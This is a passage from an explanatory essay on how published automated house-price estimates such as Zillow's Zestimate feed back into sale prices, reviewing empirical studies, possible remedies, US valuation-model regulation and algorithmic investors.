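|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3.8σ_e² | $19,600 |
| **0.15** | 5.4σ_e² | $23,200 |
| **0.4** | 10.9σ_e² | $33,100 |
| **0.5** | 15.8σ_e² | $39,800 |
| **0.6** | 24.8σ_e² | $49,800 |
| **0.9** | 399.8σ_e² | $200,000 |

An experiment that put reliance between 0.4 and 0.6 would leave a wide range for the true error. The uncertainty about δ hardly matters by comparison, since using 1/12 instead of 1/6 changes the answer in the worked case by about $100.

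At full reliance, the measured error is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The sales records then contain no information about the true error, and the operators would have to hide some estimates to learn anything about it. Measuring reliance and correcting for it is much easier before a market reaches that point.

Using a single average for α can also give the wrong result. If half of a market ignores the estimates and the other half has a reliance of 0.5, the average is 0.25, and using it in the formula overstates the true error variance by about 11% (ignoring price noise). Correcting each group separately avoids this. The formula also assumes that an estimate's error is unrelated to the noise in the sale price. That assumption fails if the website updates its estimate from the seller's list price, as Zillow does, so the operators should use the estimate from before the home was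 listed.

### Remedies and their costs

The least intrusive remedy is for the website to publish the corrected error range with each estimate, although this means disclosing that its estimates are less accurate than they appear. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the measured error variance before publication was twice σ_e². If people trust the uncorrected figures, reliance climbs to 1 and the error variance of sale prices reaches 1.83σ_e². If they know the true error and weigh the estimate accordingly, reliance settles near 0.35 and the variance is about 0.30σ_e², compared with 0.17σ_e² if no estimates were published. An accurate range would therefore prevent most of the damage in this example, provided that people read it and adjust their reliance.

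Malik and Manzoor describe a more cautious option, which is to train the model only on sales for which the estimate was hidden. Errors in past estimates then can't return through the training data, except by leakage from similar homes. However, the sample is smaller. In the earlier example of a cluster with 25 sales, the typical true error was $22,400 without feedback. If the website hides a tenth of its estimates, it has only two or three usable sales per cluster, and the typical error rises to about $23,200. Ordinary retraining on all the sales gives a typical error of $23,100 when reliance is 0.5 and $30,400 when it is 0.9. Hiding a tenth of the estimates for this purpose therefore makes the model more accurate only if reliance is fairly high. Even then, the visible estimates still move prices.

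Operators who know α could also clean the training data without hiding anything. They would solve the pricing equation for the true value, as shown earlier, and train the model on that value instead of the sale price.

For a home with a true value of $500,000, an estimate of $520,000 and a reliance of 0.5, the method corrects the sale price of $510,000 to $500,000. If the operators mistakenly put reliance at 0.4, they get about $503,300, which is still closer to the true value than the sale price is. The method keeps the whole sample, but like the error correction, it becomes unreliable as α approaches 1.

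A website could also limit who sees its estimates or which homes get them. Showing estimates only to buyers or only to sellers would be a poor choice, since unequal reliance on them can block worthwhile sales and cause wasteful ones. Withholding the least certain estimates would prevent some of the largest pricing errors. But the homes without estimates would then be unusual ones, and the model could learn little about ordinary homes from their sales.

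Malik and Manzoor note that all their remedies in effect limit how many people can see the estimates. People who lose access also lose the savings in search, which in the earlier example were about $10,000 in waiting costs for a seller who relied fully on a published estimate. Owners whose homes the website leaves out would lose these savings, while most of the benefit of cleaner data would go to other people.

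### Who has a reason to correct it

Malik and Manzoor think it plausible that platforms have little financial incentive to make these corrections, but this is a conjecture because their model doesn't treat the platform as a decision-maker. Property websites earn most of their revenue from advertising by estate agents and other local businesses. A narrow error range makes an estimate seem more informative, which probably attracts more visitors and so more advertising revenue. Hiding estimates or admitting to larger errors would tend to reduce both.

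Some platforms have also bought homes to renovate and resell. Malik and Manzoor argue that such a business gains from published estimates even when the feedback goes uncorrected, because it bears little pricing risk, wants to sell quickly and has its own data for judging prices.

Concern for reputation, ethics or the threat of regulation could counter the commercial pressure to keep published ranges narrow, and Malik and Manzoor leave open which is stronger. Zillow widened its ranges when it updated its algorithm in June 2021, so commercial pressure doesn't always keep them narrow. Malik and Manzoor expect that regulators may eventually have to impose controls like those on asset-pricing models in financial markets.

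A US federal rule on automated valuation models, which are software that values property, took effect on October 1, 2025. As Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) explains, the rule covers models that mortgage originators and secondary market issuers (firms that turn mortgages into securities for investors) use to value a consumer's main home as collateral for a loan. This definition excludes estimates that a website only shows to buyers and sellers.

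According to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which adopted the rule with five other agencies, institutions must have controls designed to produce a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent tampering with the data, limit conflicts of interest, provide for tests and reviews of random samples, and comply with the laws against discrimination. Congress wrote the first four standards into the statute and let the agencies add others, according to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). None of the five standards mentions feedback from published estimates.

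The testing requirement may not cover the problem, because the sale prices used in a test can reflect the website's influence. Suppose a website shows $520,000 for homes whose true value is $500,000, and they sell for $510,000. A lender's model trained on those sales would value such a home at $510,000, and it would pass a test against new sales. A loan for 80% of that value would be $408,000, or 81.6% of the true value. An examiner could argue that a high level of confidence requires the lender to allow for this influence, but the lender would first need an estimate of α.

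## What the housing market shows

Two research teams have measured the loop between Zestimates and house prices: Malik and Manzoor, and Fu and colleagues. Both teams collected Zillow's pages for homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh about every two weeks from early 2019, and used sudden revisions of Zillow's algorithm to separate the effect of an estimate from that of the home's merits. Both found a loop, but their results differ widely on how strongly Zestimates affect list prices, and so on how much of an error in a Zestimate feeds back into later ones.

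### From estimates to sale prices

Malik and Manzoor used records of more than 750,000 homes, in 25 snapshots between February 2019 and March 2020. They checked the Zestimate that people saw when a home went on the market against the figure that Zillow's revised algorithm later gave for the same date.

The analysis excluded homes whose displayed and revised Zestimates were within 1% of each other and matched the rest on the revised Zestimate and recorded features. After matching, the displayed figures averaged 7.1% too high in one group and 7.1% too low in the other, a gap of 14.2%. Homes in the overestimated group sold for 2.2% more. Dividing 2.2 by 14.2 gives a reliance of about 15%.

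The result comes from 2,414 sales. The standard error of the price difference is 0.6 percentage points, so reliance could plausibly lie between 0.07 and 0.24. The result depends on the assumption that matched homes did not differ in anything else that buyers could see and that affected the displayed estimate.

Malik and Manzoor report that reliance ranged from about 0.1 for large homes, worth around $500,000, to 0.5 for small ones, worth around $50,000. They suggest that small homes are more standardised and that their buyers and sellers may rely more on the website. But both figures come from a line fitted through all the sales, and the average Zestimate in the sample was about $433,000, so probably few homes were worth close to $50,000. With the published coefficients, the same line reaches zero at about $830,000, and above that it implies that a higher estimate lowers the price. The figure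 of 0.5 is therefore much less certain than the average reliance.

Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, also found that Zestimates affect sale prices, using 120,482 sales from 2017 to 2019. According to Fu and colleagues' summary of the study, people relied on the Zestimate more when other information was harder to process. That would suggest people rely on it more for unusual homes, whereas Malik and Manzoor's explanation suggests they rely on it more for standardised ones.

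### From sale prices back to estimates

In the other half of the loop, sales affect new estimates. Beside each home, Zillow displayed four or five recent sales of similar "peer" homes. Malik and Manzoor followed 1,346 homes in three Pittsburgh-area zip codes over seven snapshots and worked out how Zillow chose the peers. A peer had usually sold within the past 12 months, was within 2 km of the home and had between half and double its floor area.

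These cut-offs create a natural experiment. Two neighbouring homes may have the same Zestimate and the same peers until a house sells 1.9 km from one and 2.1 km from the other. Only the first home then gets a new peer, so if its Zestimate moves away from its neighbour's, the new sale is the likely reason. Malik and Manzoor matched homes whose peers had changed with similar homes whose peers had not. When the average peer price rose by 2.3%, 6.7% and 11.5%, the Zestimate rose by 1.9%, 4.4% and 8.6% respectively. A 1% rise in peer prices therefore raised the Zestimate by 0.66% to 0.83%.

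They also found that the average peer price alone accounted for about 96% of the variation in Zestimates. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any competent estimate of a home's value would be close to what similar homes nearby had sold for, whether or not the algorithm used those sales.

Fu and colleagues, citing Zillow's own description, say instead that the algorithm may use hundreds of comparable homes for each estimate but usually displays only five to ten. If so, replacing one displayed home should not move a Zestimate so far, unless the displayed homes carry most of the weight or the new sale coincided with a wider rise in local prices that the matching did not account for. Using many comparable homes does less to reduce an error shared by a whole neighbourhood, because every home's price contains it.

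### A disagreement about list prices

Fu and colleagues followed about 800,000 homes until March 2021. They revised the paper in June 2023, and it later appeared at EC, a conference on economics and computation, as *Does a Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2025). The results below come from the June 2023 version.

Fu and colleagues used algorithm updates in April, June and October 2019. Each update changed how the algorithm valued recorded features, so an extra bathroom might add more to a Zestimate in May than in March. They predicted each home's Zestimate from these changes and measured how prices changed with these predictions. Their method assumes that buyers and sellers did not happen to change how they valued the same features in the same way when each update occurred.

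Across 17,364 listings in 2019, a 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the list price by 0.733%. The figure fell to 0.579% among listings within about a month of an update, where the study's assumption is safest. With the list price held fixed, a 1% higher Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%. This estimate came from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, since Texas does not require sellers to disclose prices. It is also fragile, because without the June update it falls to 0.054% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

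The 0.081 leaves out any effect that reached the sale price through the list price, so it is not an estimate of reliance. Malik and Manzoor ran similar regressions on list prices (with 7,670 listings) and on sale prices with the list price held fixed. Dividing their results by the 14.2% gap puts the two studies on the same scale.

| Effect of a 1% higher Zestimate | Malik and Manzoor | Fu and colleagues |
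|---|---|---|
| **On the list price** | 0.10% | 0.73%, or 0.58% close to an update |
| **On the sale price, for a given list price** | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| **On the sale price in total** | 0.15% | About 0.7% if list prices carry through |

The studies have almost the same estimates of how buyers respond once they know the asking price, and differ only on sellers. In Fu and colleagues' regression, a 1% higher list price goes with a 0.939% higher sale price, and multiplying this by 0.733 gives the 0.7 in the last row. That figure is probably too high, because Fu and colleagues isolated the effect of the Zestimate but not that of the list price, and a high list price often reflects real qualities that buyers will pay for. A seller who asks too much only because of a mistaken Zestimate may well have to lower the price.

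Either study could be wrong about list prices. Malik and Manzoor's figure would be too low if Zillow's revised estimates had incorporated information from the listings or sales themselves. Fu and colleagues' figure would be too high if tastes for particular features shifted during 2019. Such a shift would also make the figure fall in a narrower window, and it does fall, from 0.733 to 0.579. Even the lower figure is almost six times Malik and Manzoor's.

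### How quickly an error fades

Multiplying the two halves of the loop gives the share of an error that returns. Suppose all the Zestimates in a neighbourhood are $10,000 too high. At a reliance of 0.15, sale prices rise by $1,500. If Zestimates then reflect 0.75 of any change in peer prices, which is roughly the middle of Malik and Manzoor's range, about $1,100 of the original error returns in the next round of estimates.

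| Reliance | Error after one round | Error after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **0.15** | $1,100 | $130 |
| **0.5** | $3,750 | $1,400 |
| **0.7** | $5,250 | $2,800 |

Neither paper makes this calculation, which assumes that reliance stays constant, that every home in the neighbourhood shares the error, and that it returns only through sale prices. The 0.75 comes from changes over a few weeks, and fully retrained estimates might follow prices more closely. If estimates followed prices one for one, as in Malik and Manzoor's averaging rule, the error returning in the first round would be a third larger. The error still shrinks in every round, even with the highest reliance that Fu and colleagues' figures allow.

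Fu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a simulation that also included list prices. They created 10,000 similar homes and put a small fraction on the market each week. The Zestimates were correct for the first 20 weeks. In week 21, the researchers changed every Zestimate by a random amount, raising them by 20% on average. List prices and sale prices jumped, then returned to their original levels after about 60 weeks. When the random changes averaged zero, they had no significant effect on average prices, because errors on different homes cancelled out.

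The two papers agree that individual pricing mistakes fade. In the simulation, this follows directly from the coefficients, which are all smaller than one. The coefficients also stay constant, so the simulation does not test Malik and Manzoor's main concern, that reliance itself rises.

Fu and colleagues then used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to look for lingering errors in real prices. They took homes that were already on the market when the US president declared a national emergency in March 2020, and compared their eventual sale prices with their list prices. In some zip codes, these homes sold for more than expected from their features and the 2019 pattern, and in others they sold for less. They treated this unexplained difference as a temporary disturbance. If the loop sustained errors, the gap between the two sets of zip codes should have lasted or grown.

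| Gap in 2020, higher minus lower zip codes | Zestimate before listing | List price | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May–June** | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| **July–August** | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| **September–October** | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| **November–December** | 4.0% | 2.3% | −2.7% |

Sale prices fit their conclusion that the disturbances faded within months. Zestimates support it less clearly, because their gap was almost as large at the end of the year as in the summer. That gap stopped being statistically significant partly because the last estimate is less precise, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The test is evidence against errors that keep growing, but it can't show whether the loop slowed the return to normal because it has no comparison market without Zestimates.

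### How close the market is to full reliance

If a reliance of 0.15 is the equilibrium of Malik and Manzoor's model, then R, the ratio of the website's error variance before publication to people's own, is about 7.8, as calculated earlier. Reliance can rise to 1 only if R is below 4. The figure of 7.8 is in neither paper, and it assumes that everyone uses the website and follows the model's rule for weighing it, that reliance has stopped changing, and that the true error does not depend on reliance. On those assumptions, R for the market was well above the threshold in 2019. For cheap homes it would have been exactly at the threshold, since a reliance of 0.5 implies an R of 4.

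Zillow's own accuracy figures make an R of 7.8 hard to believe. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2022 Zillow put its median error at 6.9% for homes that were not on the market. If errors follow a bell curve, that means a typical error of about 10%, or 12% after correcting for a reliance of 0.15. For R to be 7.8, people's own valuations would need a typical error of only 4.3%. The lowest error found in the older surveys was 5.3%.

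Low adoption is the likelier explanation. With Malik and Manzoor's adoption level, λ, included in the reliance rule, solving for R gives:

R = (λ / α − 1) / (1 − α)²

With α at 0.15, R is 7.8 if λ is 1 and 3.2 if λ is 0.5, and it is below 4 whenever λ is below about 0.58. When R is below 4, only low adoption keeps the market from full reliance, and reliance could rise sharply if more people started using the website. Nobody has measured λ directly. Combining Zillow's error figure with the older surveys would put it between about 0.2 and 0.7, but this mixes national figures from 2022 with a reliance estimate from three cities in 2019 and 2020.

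For homes already on the market, Zillow's stated median error was 1.9%. Part of the improvement comes from information that sellers supply when they list, including the list price. But if sellers follow Zestimates as closely as Fu and colleagues found, the list price also carries some of Zillow's earlier error back into its new estimate, and the lower error figure makes the algorithm seem better at valuing homes than it is.

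Malik and Manzoor point to Zillow's June 2021 update as a sign that the website had been overconfident in its estimates. In the three months after the update, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41% of the sale price, and the 95th-percentile error fell from 23.4% to 16.4%. Yet the range Zillow displayed around its estimates widened on average from 22.7% to 24.7%. A more accurate model should normally have narrower ranges, unless the old ones were too narrow.

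This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single update and the company may have had other reasons to show wider ranges. The measured errors also don't show how far the estimates were from true value.

### The ratchet conjecture

In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) conjecture that published estimates raise prices across the whole market. They argue that overestimates and underestimates both have this effect. In their model, an estimate is the sum of a location value and a building value.

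Suppose a website undervalues a house by $20,000. Bidders who visit see what it is worth and pay that. The algorithm attributes the extra $20,000 to a rise in the value of the location and increases its estimates for neighbouring houses. Now suppose the website overvalues a house by $20,000. The owner holds out for the website's estimate and gets it. The neighbours know that the house was worth less, conclude that the market has risen, and ask for more when they sell.

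Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million houses, with valuation errors in ranges from $5,000 to $50,000. Prices rose faster when the errors were larger and when each sale affected a wider area. They also simulated a rule that let a website publish estimates only for owners who opted in. The rule slowed the rise in prices but could remove at most the half that came from overvalued houses.

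The simulations use no actual sales data, and the upward drift follows from their assumptions. In the model, a permanent seller's market means every house sells for the higher of the published estimate and the owner's valuation, so no sale can lower an estimate. In Malik and Manzoor's 2023 model, people average the two figures instead, so it predicts no market-wide bubble.

Malik and Manzoor's data allow a rough check of the ratchet. If homes always sold for the higher of their Zestimate and their true value, those with a Zestimate 7.1% too high would have sold for 7.1% more than they were worth, and those with one 7.1% too low would have sold for what they were worth. The gap between the two groups would be 7.1%, about three times the 2.2% they found. This comparison treats the revised Zestimate as the correct value, and the sales took place before the pandemic boom gave sellers more power.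 A better test would measure the effects of high and low errors separately, since they must differ if the ratchet exists.

Silaghi and colleagues rightly object that Fu and colleagues' simulation assumes that opposite errors cancel, and that the disturbance in their March 2020 test came from outside the loop. Fu and colleagues' data also contain one upward movement of the kind the conjecture requires. Sellers on average asked for more than the Zestimate, which then rose. In Pittsburgh, the average Zestimate rose from about $223,000 before listing to $249,000 afterwards. But the rise need not be an error, since owners often renovate before they sell, and homes in Pittsburgh sold on average for less than their list prices.

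### Gains to buyers and sellers

The studies described so far concern prices. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, *Marketing Science*, 2025) estimates surplus, using data on 4,027 properties listed in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods between February and October 2019. Runshan Fu is also an author of the study of error propagation.

The paper builds a structural model of how buyers and sellers make decisions, fits it to the observed sales, and uses it to calculate what would have happened without Zestimates. Buyers and sellers in the model are unsure what a property is worth, and the Zestimate gives them an unbiased signal. With less uncertainty, sellers can wait for a buyer who values the home highly. Publishing Zestimates therefore creates surplus by improving the match between homes and buyers, a gain that Malik and Manzoor's payoff formulas leave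 out.

The journal's publisher, INFORMS, announced in *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) that Zestimates increased buyers' surplus by 5.94% and sellers' profit by 4.36% on average. Miller's university summary of the same study, *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties' Value Benefitted Market*, gives averages of 5.4% and 4.2%.

Zestimates were less accurate in poor neighbourhoods, but people there gained more because they had been more uncertain. INFORMS reports that buyers' surplus rose by 9.09% in poor neighbourhoods and 7.26% in rich ones, while sellers' profit rose by 4.78% and 4.21% respectively. The study concludes that the Zestimate reduced inequality in housing. Middle-income neighbourhoods gained least, and in Miller's figures buyers' surplus there rose by only 3.2%.

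Some people lost. Buyers did better in 73% of cases where the Zestimate was too high, and sellers did better in 44% of cases where it was too low. So more than half of the sellers whose homes Zillow undervalued gained nothing or were worse off.

According to the paper's abstract and the two summaries, the model covers how people respond to the Zestimate but not how the algorithm learns from the resulting prices, so its estimate of the information's value in 2019 leaves out that feedback. The market without Zestimates is also calculated rather than observed, because Pittsburgh had no such market in 2019. Miller notes that the model also simplifies the market by leaving out bidding wars and having buyers consider one property at a time.

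These gains are compatible with Malik and Manzoor's theory, which predicts harm mainly at full reliance. With a reliance of 0.15, R at 7.8 and the waiting costs from the earlier search example, their formulas imply that a seller loses from publication only if she would pay about $8,700 to avoid a coin toss between winning and losing $10,000. If publication saves her only the smaller amount calculated earlier, that threshold is still nearly $4,000. Almost nobody is that cautious, and a lower R would make harm even less likely.

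The two approaches differ more in their predictions. Param Vir Singh, who co-wrote the Pittsburgh study, says that making Zestimates as accurate in poor neighbourhoods as in rich ones could raise total surplus by another 31% (presumably 31% of the existing gain). In Malik and Manzoor's model, the same improvement would lower R and raise reliance, and could lead to full reliance where people's own valuations are inaccurate. Uncertainty about home values makes Zestimates valuable in poor neighbourhoods, but it also makes people there likely to depend on them.

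Evidence on failed sales would also help. Fu, Jin and Liu found no clear effect of Zestimates on the chance of a sale in 1,491 listings, but their margin of error is wide. A Zestimate 10% higher could have lowered the chance of a sale by more than three percentage points or raised it by almost as much. Malik and Manzoor found that homes whose Zestimates were too high sold about four days sooner than those whose Zestimates were too low, but this estimate is also imprecise.

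### Investors who use algorithms

Algorithms can also affect prices when their output is not published. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2024) studies investors who use algorithms to decide which houses to buy and how much to pay. These investors need digital property records, and counties in Georgia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Tennessee digitised theirs at different times between 2009 and 2021. Raymond compares prices and purchases before and after each county digitised its records.

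A county might digitise its records just as its economy is picking up, which would raise prices anyway. Counties often digitised in batches, so Raymond compared houses that had digital records with neighbouring houses that didn't yet have them. Both groups shared the same local economy, but algorithms could value only the first. The effects appeared mainly in that group.

After digitisation, investors using algorithms bought six times as many houses as before, though they made up only about 10% of investor activity. Other investors stayed in the market but moved towards houses that algorithms are bad at valuing, such as older ones that might contain lead paint.

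Digitisation raised prices most for homes with minority owners. Before digitisation, these owners received about 5% less than White owners for similar homes in similar neighbourhoods. The gap remained when Raymond used photographs to account for how well the homes were kept. Investors who used algorithms paid the same whatever the owner's race. Digitisation raised the average sale price of minority-owned homes by 5%, or about $5,000, and that of White-owned homes by 1%. The racial price gap disappeared within six years.

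People who didn't use the algorithms accounted for most of this change. Families buying a home to live in make up about 80% of the market, and the amount by which they underpaid minority owners fell from 5% to 3%. Raymond says this happened because these families had to bid against the new investors and because sellers set their asking prices by looking at recent sales nearby. A valuation that only a few buyers can see may therefore influence prices throughout a neighbourhood.

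Higher prices transfer money from buyers to sellers, so these results do not establish that total surplus rose. They also show a limitation of using true value as a standard. If v is the price that would have prevailed without the algorithms, it includes the 5% penalty, so removing the penalty counts as a pricing error.

Raymond also checked whether the investors had overpaid for minority-owned homes. The investors' returns on resale were about the same as for White-owned homes, which suggests that they had not. But they resold in a market that their own purchases had changed. Raymond got the same result using tax assessors' valuations instead of resale prices, although assessors often base their valuations on recent sales too. Ordinary buyers, who could inspect the homes themselves, also became willing to pay more for them, which is stronger evidence that the investors had not overpaid.
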